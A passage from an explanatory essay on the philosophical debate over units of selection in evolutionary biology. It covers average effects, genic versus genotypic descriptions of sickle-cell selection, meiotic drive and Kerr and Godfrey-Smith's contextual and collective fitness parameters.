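Sober replied to Sterelny and Kitcher in 1990 that their criticisms were mistaken and that they had misunderstood the biological question about units of selection. In his 1984 book, he had asked whether a trait spread because it benefited genes, organisms or groups. Proving that one can describe every case in terms of genes does not answer that question.

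In *The Illusory Riches of Sober's Monism*, Kitcher, Sterelny and Waters replied that a selection process can have several equally adequate representations, so it is a mistake to look for its one real unit of selection. Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, rejects two claims that she attributes to all three: that they can give independent causal accounts of every selection process in terms of genes, and that this would dissolve the old problems about units.

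The two sides were partly answering different questions. The moth example undermines one of Sober's premises about causation, but it has little bearing on whether group selection occurs. Someone who counts average effects as causes can still hold that the mouse t-allele spreads by meiotic drive and becomes rarer when groups die out.

In *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, Waters rejected the requirement together with a second assumption, that every selection process has a uniquely correct description of the forces at work and the level at which each acts. The two assumptions support each other. If causes must have uniform effects, S is disqualified in the sickle-cell case, and the genotype looks like the only candidate left. Without the requirement, claims about the allele and claims about the genotype can both be causal, and one needs some further reason to say that only one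 of them is correct. Waters did not conclude that selection is unreal. He thought that philosophers should temper their realism about it and revise their account of probabilistic causation. (He later proposed testing causal claims by intervention.)

Glennan (2002), in *Contextual Unanimity and the Units of Selection Problem*, agreed that the artifact charge depends on a mistaken principle about causes, but he wanted to replace that principle with an account based on mechanisms. For sickle-cell anaemia, such an account would focus on the red blood cells. Those of an AS child contain enough of the altered haemoglobin to hinder the parasite and enough of the ordinary kind to keep the cells working. The mechanism involves both alleles, which favours the genotype description without any assumption about uniform effects.

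Sober later changed his position too. He dates the change to *A Critical Review of Philosophical Work on the Units of Selection Problem* (1994), which he wrote with David Sloan Wilson, but it did not make him a genic monist. In *Unto Others* (1998), he and Wilson criticised the "averaging fallacy", in which a biologist averages fitnesses across groups, finds that the type with the higher average spreads, and concludes that no group selection took place. The error is in that conclusion, so a biologist can avoid it and still accept that some averages measure causal effects.

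The requirement also affects what counts as an adaptation, because on Sober's account an adaptation must have been a positive causal factor for reproductive success. *Some Adaptations Were Not Positive Causal Factors for Reproductive Success* examines a case where this account conflicts with a rival, and proposes a new definition instead.

### Average effects in medicine and genetics

Dupré's main example was a hypothetical case in which smoking makes lung cancer twelve times as likely on average, but protects a few people with a rare constitution. If a cause must have the same effect in every context, it is then strictly false that smoking causes lung cancer. Since nobody can rule out that such people exist, nobody would have good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer.

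Ellery Eells, who had written about probabilistic causation with Sober, replied that causal claims are always about a particular population. On his view, smoking causes cancer among people without the rare constitution, prevents it among those who have it, and is a "mixed" factor in the population as a whole. Dupré agreed that a causal claim must refer to a population, but he wanted one that researchers can identify in advance. On Eells's view, researchers would not know which population their claim was about until they had found every relevant factor.

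Dupré proposed that C causes E if it raises the probability of E in a fair sample, meaning one with the same mixture of other causes as the whole population. Christopher Hitchcock states this as a formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique*:

Σ P(E | C and B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | not-C and B) × P(B),

where each sum runs over all the contexts B. Hitchcock points out that Eells himself used the difference between the two sides as a measure of "average degree of causal significance". In Hitchcock's view, they agreed about which factors are causally relevant and disagreed about how best to use the word "cause".

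Medical researchers measure nearly the same difference, which they call the average treatment effect. This is the average outcome if everyone in a population received a treatment, minus the average outcome if nobody did. A randomised trial estimates it by assigning patients at random to receive the treatment or not, so that both groups have about the same mixture of ages, genes and habits. Dupré argued that if average effects were not causal, researchers would learn almost nothing about causes from such trials, although they are the best evidence of causation there is.

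A positive average can nevertheless hide a subgroup that the treatment harms. Suppose that 70% of patients with some disease survive without a drug. The drug raises survival to 80% in nine patients out of ten, but lowers it to 40% in the tenth, who has a rare enzyme. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, one would expect 700 survivors without the drug and 760 with it, of whom 720 lack the enzyme and 40 have it. The average effect is

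0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6 percentage points.

A drug that raised every patient's chance of survival by 6 percentage points would give the same average result. It would be reasonable to say that the original drug caused 60 extra patients to survive, but it would be a serious mistake to infer that it is good for every patient. If a quarter of the patients had the enzyme, the drug's average effect would be zero, and if half had it, the drug would do more harm than good.

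Eells thought this dependence on the mixture disqualified the average, which he called "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". He imagined that smoking prevents heart attacks in people who exercise and causes them in people who don't, so that its overall effect depends on how many people exercise. Dupré replied that this is unsurprising, because the effect of smoking also depends on human biochemistry, and a population's habits can matter in the same way.

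Weinberger argues that Eells treated two problems as one. The first is confounding, in which something other than the suspected cause biases the comparison, as the beer does when one compares happy and unhappy drinkers. The second is variation in the size or direction of the effect. An average over confounded data may not measure any effect, but once the confounding is removed, it measures a real effect even if individuals respond differently. Weinberger also distinguishes two ways a relationship can be stable. It may still hold when someone changes the cause, or when the background changes. He thinks the first kind of stability makes a relationship causal, while the second is a matter of degree.

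*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) also separates the existence of an effect from its size. It first defines mathematically when an outcome or event has a causal effect on another event, and then proposes separate measures of the effect's nature and strength. A drug that saved as many patients as it killed would still have effects, even though they averaged to zero, and so does S at equilibrium.

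Geneticists also distinguish an association from an effect. The statistician and population geneticist R. A. Fisher distinguished the average excess of an allele, which is the observed difference between its carriers and carriers of the alternative, from the average effect of a gene substitution. Fisher defined the average effect by statistical regression, but it also has a causal reading. If we picked copies of A at random just after conception and turned each one into S, leaving everything else alone, the average effect would be the resulting average change in fitness.

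Under random mating, this average change is p × 0.1 − q × 0.8, which equals the difference between the averaged gene fitnesses of S and A in the sickle-cell calculation. That difference is therefore the average effect of a change that one could in principle make. Random mating works like random assignment in a trial because it gives A and S the same mixture of partners.

This need not hold under other systems of mating. Suppose a plant with the same three genotype fitnesses has fertilised itself for many generations, so that nearly every individual is AA or SS. The average fitness is then about 0.2 for copies of S and about 0.9 for copies of A, so S appears to lower fitness by 0.7. But changing one A to S in a typical AA plant would produce an AS plant and raise its fitness by 0.1. The averages are misleading because of confounding: S is nearly always paired with another S.

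Williams was right that every allele has an average fitness, but the difference between two such averages measures an allele's effect only under some conditions. Even under random mating, it measures only the effect of changing a few copies. Changing half of all A alleles into S would alter the allele frequencies p and q, which would change the effect of each further substitution.

### Genotypes as averages

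The fitness of 0.9 for AA is also an average. Some AA children live beside a swamp, others live in a dry village on a hill, and some sleep under a net. Having one S allele protects a child who catches malaria but does little for one who never does. It also carries a small risk of dangerous complications at high altitude or during extreme exertion. If even one AS child dies of these complications but would have lived as AA, being AS fails the uniform-effect requirement too. A strict version of the requirement therefore threatens the genotype-level claims that Sober and Lewontin used it to defend.

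One response is to accept that averages can describe causes, at least when nothing confounds them. The other is to conclude that selection is not a cause at any level. Philosophers who take the second view are called statisticalists, and their opponents are called causalists. Matthen and Ariew's *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection* (2002) is an influential statement of statisticalism.

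Matthen and Ariew distinguish vernacular fitness, the competitive advantage an organism gets from its heritable traits, from predictive fitness, the expected rate at which a type will increase. They regard predictive fitness as a measure of change and not a cause of it, much as Rosenberg regarded selection coefficients. Vernacular fitness sounds more like a cause, but they argue that its parts do not combine as forces do. A physicist can calculate the gravitational and electrical forces on an oil drop separately and add them. Nobody has a comparable rule for an animal that resists malaria, is rather weak and runs very fast. Biologists have to count offspring to find its overall fitness.

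Matthen and Ariew also deny that selection can act on its own, as gravity can. Suppose nearly all homozygotes die and heterozygotes thrive. If the organisms reproduced asexually, heterozygotes would soon take over completely. If inheritance blended the parents' characteristics, the population would settle on some intermediate type that survives. With Mendelian inheritance, heterozygotes go on producing homozygotes that die. The differences in survival are the same in all three cases but the results differ, so they think it makes no sense to ask what selection would do apart from some system of inheritance.

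Matthen and Ariew illustrate their own view with two investments. Someone puts $100 into a fund that grows by 6% a year and $100 into one that grows by 2%. The total grows by 4% in the first year and by about 4.04% in the second. After forty years the first fund holds about $1,029 and the second about $221, and the total is growing by 5.3% a year. Growth speeds up because the faster fund becomes a larger part of the total, not because an extra force acts on it. They think natural selection is likewise the total of many births and deaths that have their own causes.

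If they are right, the dispute over whether selection acts on S or on AS is about how to add up individual lives. The individual deaths still have causes, such as a parasite or a blocked blood vessel, but selection is not a further cause.

Causalists can begin with individual traits instead of their combined effect. On a sooty trunk, a bird is less likely to find a dark moth than a pale one because the dark moth is harder to see. This comparison is causal, and it doesn't require adding the effect of camouflage to those of speed or disease resistance. Similarly, an investor would want to know why one of the two funds grows faster, and in biology the answer often includes a difference in heritable traits. The example of the funds takes their growth rates as given, which may be why they seem to need no further cause.

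The philosopher Roberta Millstein has defended selection as a causal process in populations, in which physical differences between organisms affect how well they reproduce. Drift, in contrast, is a process in which such differences are irrelevant. Matthen and Ariew give two examples. In one, an animal with poor eyesight falls off a cliff while its sharp-eyed rival survives. In the other, lightning kills the sharp-eyed animal. They object to crediting the first death to selection and the second to drift, because a biologist has already allowed for lightning in estimating how much good eyesight improves an animal's chances, and because one generally can't say how much of a particular history was due to chance.

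This objection is convincing about single histories, but a causalist doesn't need to say how much each cause contributed to a single history. Smoking causes lung cancer in the population even though doctors usually cannot tell which of a smoker's tumours would have appeared anyway. Likewise, good eyesight can cause better survival in a population of animals even if nobody can say how much it contributed to one animal's long life.

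Matthen and Ariew concede that predictive fitness may count as a probabilistic cause. They deny only that it is a cause in the sense that suits fundamental physical processes. They argue that evolution is a statistical trend, like the flow of heat through a pot of water on a stove. The heat seems to flow smoothly upwards, but at a smaller scale there are many irregular movements and local reversals.

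But few of the causes that people care about would meet that standard. Turning up the stove makes water boil sooner, even though the flow of heat is a trend among molecules. The dispute about genes requires only that selection be a probabilistic cause in a population, since neither Williams nor Sober claimed that it is a fundamental physical process. Even if the stronger form of statisticalism were correct, it would not help Williams, because the fitness of a gene and the fitness of a genotype would then be summaries in the same sense.

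## Treating the partner gene as part of the environment

An average effect can be causal and still explain very little. When S has a frequency of 0.05, its average effect combines a gain of 0.1 when paired with A and a loss of 0.8 when paired with another S. Someone who knows only the average can't tell why S is spreading now or why it will stop. In "The Return of the Gene" (1988), Sterelny and Kitcher therefore went beyond attacking the uniform-effect requirement and proposed a gene-level account in which each of the two alleles at a locus is part of the other's environment.

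Thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic and harms one in the desert. Biologists say that fur has different effects in different environments, not that selection acts only on combinations of fur and climate. Sterelny and Kitcher thought the same about S, which shares a cell with its partner allele and thousands of other genes. In a sentence Lloyd quotes, they wrote that the alleles "form parts of one another's environments".

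### Genotype fitness as the success of one allele beside another

A genotype's fitness describes organisms, but it can also describe the gene copies they carry. Suppose each AS organism leaves four offspring. Half receive S and half receive A, so each copy leaves two copies of itself. An AA organism with four offspring passes on four copies of A, which is also two for each copy it had. With normal inheritance, a gene copy leaves half as many copies as its bearer leaves offspring. The relative fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.2 therefore apply to gene copies as well as to organisms.

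On this reading, 0.9 is the success of an A beside another A, and 0.2 is the success of an S beside another S. The heterozygote's fitness of 1 is both the success of an S beside an A and the success of an A beside an S. These are context-specific gene fitnesses, one for each allele with each partner. Averaging them over the partners gives the gene fitnesses that Sober and Lewontin criticised.

Context-specific fitnesses avoid the loss of information that Sober and Lewontin complained about. Three alleles can have nine combinations of allele and partner, and the nine context-specific fitnesses include all six genotype fitnesses. (Lloyd objects that this makes the gene-level account depend on the genotype-level one.)

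If the partner gene is part of the environment, heterozygote superiority becomes a case of frequency-dependent selection, because the spread of S changes the usual environment of its copies. Biologists often explain such selection with the game of hawks and doves, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals of the same species meet over a prize. Hawks fight for it, while doves give way to hawks and share with other doves.

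Suppose that winning the prize adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 18. Two doves get 1 each on average. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. If two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured, for an average of −8.

| | Beside A, or against a dove | Beside S, or against a hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | 0.9 | 1 |
| Copy of S | 1 | 0.2 |
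| Dove | 1 | 0 |
| Hawk | 2 | −8 |

An animal facing a dove gains 1 by being a hawk, and an animal facing a hawk loses 8 by being one. For S, the corresponding figures are +0.1 and −0.8, in the same proportion. Hawks therefore spread while they are rare and settle at a frequency of one in nine, as S does. Biologists don't usually call the average success of hawks an artifact, and they readily say that selection favours hawks when doves are common.

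When a hawk meets a dove, one gains what the other loses, whereas S and A in the same body survive or die together and, with normal inheritance, leave equal numbers of copies. *Pluralism, realism and the units of selection* (Boucher 2020) explains that Sober and Wilson use such a common fate as a sign that selection acts on the larger unit, and that they treat an organism as a unit because its cells share one. This gives a reason for describing the AS child as a unit, but replacing one allele while leaving its partner alone still has an effect. Similarly, two climbers on a rope may live or die together, and one can still ask whether a heavier climber would have been safer with the same partner.

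### Two populations of gene copies

Sterelny and Kitcher made the environments explicit by dividing all copies of the gene into two populations, those partnered with an A and those partnered with an S. If S has a frequency of 0.05, a group of 10,000 newborns includes 9,025 AA, 950 AS and 25 SS children, who carry 20,000 copies of the gene.

| | Beside A | Beside S |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at birth | 19,000 | 1,000 |
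| Copies of S at birth | 950 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Copies that survive | 17,195 | 960 |
| Copies of S that survive | 950 (5.5%) | 10 (1.0%) |

S becomes more common in the first population and much rarer in the second. The first is nineteen times as large, so S rises from 5% to about 5.3% overall, the same result as before.

Within each population, the effect of S has a constant direction. S always does better than A when its partner is A, and always does worse when its partner is S. The division therefore satisfies even Sober's requirement at this locus. Sterelny and Kitcher didn't need this result, since they rejected the requirement, but it is useful against someone who accepts the requirement.

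An obvious objection is that each heterozygote now belongs to both populations. Its S copy has an A partner and its A copy has an S partner, so the 950 AS children appear in both columns of the table. Populations in biology are normally groups of organisms that live in different places or breed separately, and it seems artificial to split a child's gene pair between two populations.

Sterelny and Kitcher answer that the two populations consist of copies of genes, not children, and that no copy belongs to both. A body is part of the environment in which a copy succeeds or fails. Similarly, in the hawk-dove game, a single fight between a hawk and a dove counts once among the contests against doves and once among the contests against hawks.

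This removes the contradiction, but the grouping is still artificial. The copies beside A don't form a lasting group, since inheritance gives them new partners in every generation. A biologist looking for populations that could evolve separately would never group them this way. But the argument requires only a way of sorting copies by a condition that affects their success, and the partner is clearly such a condition.

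Other loci pose a more awkward problem because they multiply the number of environments. In the grasshopper *Moraba scurra*, a form of one chromosome can have either of two partners, and the second chromosome pair can have any of three genotypes, which makes six environments. With ten interacting loci that have two alleles each, an allele has two possible partners and 19,683 possible genotypes at the other nine loci, which makes 39,366 environments. Sterelny and Kitcher had used the polluted wood to argue against such fine divisions. They can consistently stop dividing wherever a coarser account explains enough, because they allow effects to vary within an environment. But whether an account explains enough is a judgement about usefulness, and a genotype model with a few averaged fitnesses may also explain enough.

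### Waters's two genetic environments

Waters developed the idea into a model of two selection processes in *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*. A copy of the gene can be in either of two genetic environments, one containing an A and the other an S. Selection favours S in the first and A in the second. In this model, averaged gene fitness combines the results of the two processes, and we need not treat it as a cause in its own right.

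His model answers the objection from equilibrium because selection among alleles continues within each environment even when the overall frequency stays the same. When S has a frequency of one in nine, A and S have the same average fitness. But selection raises the share of S from 11.1% to 12.2% among copies beside an A, and lowers it from 11.1% to 2.4% among copies beside an S. These changes cancel because eight times as many copies are beside an A as beside an S.

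The model also works for the example with lethal homozygotes. Every A dies and every a survives when the partner is A, and the reverse happens when the partner is a. Selection is as strong as possible in both environments, although there appears to be none when fitness is averaged across them. The explanation is like the physicist's account of the book on the table, except that the component forces are assigned to alleles. Sober and Lewontin were right that averaging hides these components, but it doesn't follow that only a genotype model can describe them.

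Population geneticists already had models of this type. Waters cites one that Howard Levene published in 1953, in which organisms settle at random in several niches, selection favours different types in each, and the survivors mate in a single pool. Gene copies likewise settle at random beside an A or an S and return to a common pool in the next generation. One difference is that Levene kept each niche's contribution fixed. In the sickle-cell case, the share of copies paired with an S equals the frequency of S, so it grows from 5% to 11.1% as S spreads to equilibrium. The average therefore changes even though the effects within each environment stay the same.

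Waters concluded that every model of selection separates what selection acts on from its environment, and that rival models may include the same causes but put the boundary in different places. In the genotype model, selection acts on S and A together, and malaria is part of the environment. In the gene model, selection acts on S, and A is part of the environment along with malaria. Both models imply that a child with one copy of each allele survives malaria better than a child with two copies of A.

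Biologists don't always treat the skin as the boundary of the environment, though it may seem the natural one because everything inside it develops and dies together. A person's stomach acid, for example, is part of the environment of a bacterium living in the person's gut. Whether an allele's partner can likewise be part of its environment depends on whether one is following the success of the organism or that of the allele.

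### Mimicry and contrived frequency dependence

Sober and Lewontin had anticipated the appeal to frequency dependence. They distinguished biologically genuine cases, such as mimicry, from cases where the dependence is only a mathematical contrivance. Some harmless butterflies gain protection by looking like poisonous ones. If the mimics become common, birds eat more of them without harm and stop avoiding the pattern, so each mimic is in more danger. But the spread of S does not change the prospects of an AS child.

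This is a real difference, but hawks and doves aren't clearly a case of genuine frequency dependence. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 whether hawks are rare or common. As hawks spread, only the frequency of such meetings changes. If that makes frequency dependence a contrivance, then one of the standard examples of frequency-dependent selection is a contrivance as well. Sober and Lewontin could accept this and say that the pair of contestants has the stable payoffs, as they said of mating pairs, but that would considerably revise how biologists describe animal conflict.

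A hawk fights many opponents in its life, so its own prospects get worse as hawks spread. A single copy of S has only one partner until its bearer dies, but its descendants meet a new partner in each generation, so a line of copies encounters the whole mixture much as a hawk does.

Mimicry can also be divided into stable contexts. A mimic that meets a bird with a given history of good and bad meals has the same chance of escape whether mimics are rare or common, but the number of birds with each history changes. The contrast between mimicry and heterozygote superiority therefore depends partly on how much of the situation one holds fixed, and it gives no general reason to exclude the partner allele from the environment. It does show a practical advantage of the genotype model, which lets a biologist follow sickle-cell anaemia without frequency-dependent fitnesses.

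### Brandon's argument from screening off

Brandon (1982), in *The Levels of Selection*, held that writers on units of selection had confused two questions. One was Wimsatt's question about which units are selected. The other was at what level selection occurs. (Brandon used "fitness" for actual reproductive success and "adaptedness" for the expected success that most of the others called fitness.) He approached the second question through a relation called screening off. One factor screens off another from an outcome if, once the first is known, the second makes no further difference to the probability of the outcome, but not the other way round. For reproductive success E:

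P(E | phenotype and genotype) = P(E | phenotype) ≠ P(E | genotype).

Suppose again that dark moths on sooty trees have a 60% chance of survival and pale ones 40%. An experimenter injects half of the young moths that carry the dark allele with a substance that makes them pale. The injected moths survive 40% of the time, like other pale moths, and the untreated ones 60%. Someone who knows only that a moth has the dark allele would estimate its chance of survival at 50%, but anyone who knows its colour can't improve their estimate by also learning its genotype. Brandon concluded that selection among organisms acts at the level of phenotypes, which is a more precise version of Mayr's claim that birds see wings and not genes.

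Sterelny and Kitcher replied that the tampering changes the gene's environment. They had defined what a gene is "for" relative to a particular partner allele and a standard environment, and a body full of the injected substance isn't standard. Replacing the pale allele with the dark one raises survival on sooty trees by 20 percentage points in an ordinary body but makes no difference in an injected one. So the allele's effect depends on its surroundings, as the effect of wing colour depends on the trees.

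The same reasoning would count against phenotypes. If someone washes the soot off the trees, a dark moth keeps its colour but loses its advantage. The moth's conspicuousness to birds then screens off its wing colour, because a bird that can't see a moth won't eat it, whatever its colour. Screening off tends to pick out whichever cause is closer to the outcome. A driver's pressure on the accelerator makes no difference to engine speed once the throttle's position is fixed, but it is still a cause of that speed. Brandon could restrict the comparison to properties of the organism and leave out its relation to the trees, but he would then be assuming a boundary between organism and environment, which is what is in dispute.

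The argument also does not favour genotypes over single alleles, since phenotypes screen off both. Comparing genotypes and alleles directly does not favour genotypes either, because the gene-level account refers to an S *beside an A*, and a child has that combination if and only if the child is AS. Neither description can vary while the other stays fixed, so neither can screen off the other. The genotype does screen off S considered without its partner. When S has a frequency of 0.05, the average fitness of a copy of S is 0.96, but the fitness of a copy known to be in an AS child is 1, and someone who already knows that the child is AS learns nothing more about fitness from hearing about the S.

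### From genic monism to pluralism

The argument about partners can't support genic monism, because if one biologist may move the partner allele out of the selected thing and into the environment, another may move it back. Sterelny and Kitcher accepted this and defended the pluralist position that Dawkins had reached in 1982. They wrote that there is "no privileged way to segment the causal chain" (quoted in Boucher). Lloyd reports that in 1990, Kitcher, Sterelny and Waters called the search for the real unit of selection "an exercise in muddled metaphysics".

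Sterelny and Kitcher called their view a kind of instrumentalism, which in philosophy of science means treating a theoretical idea as a useful tool and not as a description of something real. They applied it to "targets of selection", the entities on which selection supposedly acts, and said that these do not exist. They accepted that alleles, children and deaths from malaria exist, and denied only that there is a further fact about whether the target was the S allele or the AS child. Waters may disagree, since he thinks of selection as a force acting on a target, as Lloyd notes.

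In 2002 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould rejected this sort of pluralism as conventionalism, which he took to mean choosing between theories by how satisfying people find them. He thought the genic and organismic views make different factual claims, so they cannot both be right. Boucher reaches a related conclusion, that we must choose between realism and pluralism about units of selection, but leaves open which.

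The choice is less stark for sickle-cell anaemia. It is an objective fact that S does better than A when the partner gene is A, and that AS children survive better than AA children. Someone can be a realist about both facts while treating the boundary between gene and environment as a convention. The two accounts conflict only if each includes the claim that it is the only correct one. Gould's objection therefore applies to a dispute between two kinds of monist, but it does not show that the accounts are incompatible.

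### Whether the gene's view has a special status

Sterelny and Kitcher's pluralism somewhat favored the genic view. They claimed that every selection process has a fully adequate description in terms of genes, but made no matching claim for organisms or groups. Boucher notes that they saw gene frequencies as a common measure of all evolutionary change, which gave them a practical reason to prefer the genic view. Lloyd thinks their arguments lead to genic reductionism, which is odd for a form of pluralism because pluralists usually oppose reduction. She contrasts their view with kinds of pluralism in which each level of description is indispensable, or in which a full account needs several levels together.

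Meiotic drive gives the preference some support. If a male mouse with one t-allele passes it to 90% of his offspring and has ten, the t leaves nine copies and the partner allele leaves one. Two context-specific gene fitnesses can represent that difference, which a single fitness for the male would leave out.

The claim must also cover groups, where the environment has to include neighbours as well as partner alleles. Boucher describes an example by Sterelny and Paul Griffiths (1999) in which some beavers help to build dams and others only use them. The idle beavers do better than the builders in any one group, but everyone does better in a group of builders. Suppose that builders have a fitness of 4 among builders and 1 among idlers, while idlers have 5 among builders and 2 among idlers. If 80% of each type live among their own kind, builders average 3.4 and idlers 2.6. These averages alone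 don't show the advantage of living among builders, but a biologist can show it by counting neighbours as part of the environment, without assigning any fitness to groups.

Even if such a description always exists, that is a weak reason to think it is the best one in a particular case. One can describe any journey as a list of coordinates, but that does not make coordinates the best way to give directions. Pluralism requires only that the gene's view is never excluded, and a universal genic description would show this.

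In 2005, replying to Lloyd in *Why Genic and Multilevel Selection Theories Are Here to Stay*, Waters retracted the claim that a gene-level account is always available, so he could no longer argue from generality. He still maintained that the sickle-cell trait has more than one correct causal account.

Boucher uses the term "local pluralism" for pluralism about some processes but not others, and he considers it unstable. He is criticizing Sterelny and Griffiths, who allowed several descriptions for selection in groups like the beavers' but held that there is a fact of the matter about superorganisms, colonies so integrated that they resemble a single organism. Boucher argues that if selection has a real target in one case, it is hard to maintain that the target is a matter of convention in another. This is a serious problem for anyone who says that targets of selection do not exist, but less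 of one for Waters, who can say that some processes have several correct descriptions and others have only one. Whether an AS parent passes on its two alleles equally often is a matter of fact, and it determines whether one fitness for the parent is enough to describe the success of both alleles.

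## Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's translation between the two descriptions

Two numbers are enough to describe what an AS parent passes on. They can be the number of copies that A and S each leave, or the total number of copies and A's share of it. Either pair can be calculated from the other. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, developed this point into a translation between models that assign fitness to single genes and models that assign it to organisms. They were mainly interested in whether helpful behaviour evolves through selection among groups of animals, but the same mathematics applies to alleles paired in a body.

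### Two sets of parameters

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's model has a very large population of "particles" of two types, A and B. In each generation the particles gather into groups of n members and leave copies of themselves. The groups then dissolve, and the copies form new groups. The groups might be herds of animals, or the pairs of alleles at one locus in each organism, in which case n is 2. The number of copies a particle leaves depends on its own type and on i, the number of A's in its group.

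The contextual description assigns fitness only to particles and treats the group as part of their environment:

- αᵢ is the expected number of copies that each A leaves in a group with i A's.
- βᵢ is the expected number of copies that each B leaves in such a group.

The collective description assigns a fitness to the whole group and records how the members divide its output:

- πᵢ is the total number of copies that come from a group with i A's.
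- φᵢ is the fraction of those copies that are A's.

Four equations translate between them:

- πᵢ = iαᵢ + (n − i)βᵢ
- φᵢ = iαᵢ / [iαᵢ + (n − i)βᵢ]
- αᵢ = φᵢπᵢ / i
- βᵢ = (1 − φᵢ)πᵢ / (n − i)

Suppose a group of five has two A's, which leave 3 copies each, and three B's, which leave 4 each. The group's output is 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 18 copies, and A's share is 6/18, or one third. Starting instead from the group's output and A's share, a third of 18 is 6 copies, so each of the two A's left 3. A's share fell from two fifths of the group to one third of its output.

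### The sickle-cell case

In the sickle-cell case, S plays the part of B, and i counts the copies of A in a child. With the same illustrative genotype fitnesses as before, the parameters are:

| | SS (i = 0) | AS (i = 1) | AA (i = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the pair, π | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A's share, φ | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Copies left by each A, α | – | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Copies left by each S, β | 0.1 | 0.5 | – |

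The values of α and β are half the context-specific fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.2, which makes no difference to the frequencies.

When S is rare, nearly every gene copy has an A as its partner. A copy of S then leaves 0.5 copies and a copy of A leaves 0.45, so S multiplies about 11% faster. When A is rare, nearly every partner is an S, and A leaves five times as many copies as S does (0.5 against 0.1). Each allele therefore spreads when rare, and neither can eliminate the other. This also follows from the heterozygote having the highest fitness, but only if A and S get equal shares of the heterozygote's output.

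Neither set of parameters predicts the next generation without the proportions of the different groups. If fᵢ is the proportion of groups with i A's, the frequency of A after selection is

p′ = Σ fᵢ(i/n)αᵢ / w̄ = Σ fᵢφᵢπᵢ / π̄,

where w̄ is the average output of a particle and π̄ is the average output of a group. Suppose S has a frequency of 5%. Under random mating, it rises to about 5.3%, as before. Now suppose there are no heterozygotes, so that 95% of children are AA and 5% are SS. The allele frequency and all the fitnesses are the same as before, but S falls to 1.2%, because every copy of it is now in a child with sickle-cell anaemia.

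Predicting further generations also requires a rule for how new groups form, such as random mating. If the rule and the fitnesses stay constant, the starting frequency of A determines its frequency in every later generation. Biologists call a model with this property dynamically sufficient.

### What averaging discards

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith say in a note that their allele fitnesses are context-specific, like Waters's, and not the averages that Sober and Lewontin discussed. Under random mating, the averaged fitness of A is pα₂ + qα₁, which mixes the effects of A with the frequencies of its partners. Their model lists the fitnesses and the group frequencies separately.

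It follows that the artifact charge is much weaker against context-specific fitnesses than against averages, though Kerr and Godfrey-Smith draw no conclusion about the charge themselves. Unlike the averages, α and β stay constant as S spreads and still reflect the deaths that continue at equilibrium.

The context-specific numbers also distinguish the sickle-cell population from the one with the same averages, in which AA, AS and SS have fitnesses of about 0.903, 0.95 and 1.15. In the sickle-cell population, β₀ is 0.1 and α₁ is 0.5, so A recovers when it is rare. It does not recover in the other population, where β₀ is 0.575 and α₁ is 0.475.

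In sickle-cell anaemia, α and β are only the genotype fitnesses divided by two, but this does not hold when a heterozygote passes on its alleles unequally.

### Meiotic drive

In meiotic drive, one allele of a mixed pair gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm, as the mouse t-allele does. Some driving alleles disable the sperm that do not carry them. Suppose B drives, so A gets 40% of the output of an AB organism with a fitness of 1. Then φ₁ is 0.4, α₁ is 0.4 and β₁ is 0.6.

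Suppose also that AA and BB organisms have a fitness of 1, so that α₂ and β₀ are both 0.5. B then has a higher fitness than A with either partner, at 0.6 versus 0.5 when paired with an A and 0.5 versus 0.4 when paired with a B. If both alleles start at 50%, A falls to 45% in one generation, even though no genotype survives or reproduces better than another. Using only the three genotype fitnesses, we would predict no change, so a collective model gives the right answer only because it also includes φ.

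Drive can also occur alongside fitness differences between organisms. In the following invented cases, the heterozygote still has a fitness of 1 and gives A a 40% share, but the fitnesses of AA and BB vary.

| Fitness of AA | Fitness of BB | Beside an A | Beside a B | Outcome under random mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | B wins, 0.60 to 0.55 | B wins, 0.45 to 0.40 | B replaces A |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | A wins, 0.65 to 0.60 | A wins, 0.40 to 0.35 | A replaces B |
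| 1.3 | 0.9 | A wins, 0.65 to 0.60 | B wins, 0.45 to 0.40 | Either can win if it is common enough |
| 1.1 | 0.7 | B wins, 0.60 to 0.55 | A wins, 0.40 to 0.35 | Both persist |

In every row AA organisms are the fittest and BB organisms the least fit, so the order of the genotype fitnesses does not show which allele will win. In the last row both alleles persist even though the heterozygote is not the fittest genotype. The outcome in each case can be predicted from two comparisons of the contextual numbers. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith show that, ties aside, these four patterns are the only ones possible in groups of two.

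Kerr and Godfrey-Smith also match each pattern with a game. The first row is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which A cooperates and B defects. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. This game cannot describe alleles with normal inheritance, because it requires a defector to do better than the cooperator it is paired with, and two alleles in the same heterozygote leave equal numbers of copies. The hawk-dove game cannot describe them for the same reason, so it resembles the last row more closely than it resembles sickle-cell anaemia.

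Lewontin returned to the subject with Elisabeth Lloyd and the population geneticist Marcus Feldman in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation* (Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman 2008). They object that the phrase "the fitnesses of alleles" misleadingly implies that one number per allele is enough. Each allele needs a number for every genotype in which it occurs, so they conclude that it has no fitness independent of genotypes. They add that biologists can measure the three genotype fitnesses and the strength of drive, whereas α and β confound the contribution of the organism with that of its eggs or sperm.

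They are right that a single number such as α₁ = 0.4 is ambiguous. It could come from a heterozygote with a fitness of 1 that gives A a 40% share, or from one with a fitness of 0.8 that gives A half. But β₁ would be 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so α₁ and β₁ together remove the ambiguity. Both descriptions need four numbers when there is drive and three when there is not. The objection is therefore stronger as a point about which quantities are convenient to measure than about lost information. It also counts against any claim that alleles have fitnesses independent of their partners, but Kerr and Godfrey-Smith do not make that claim.

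### Genic selection as a process and as a perspective

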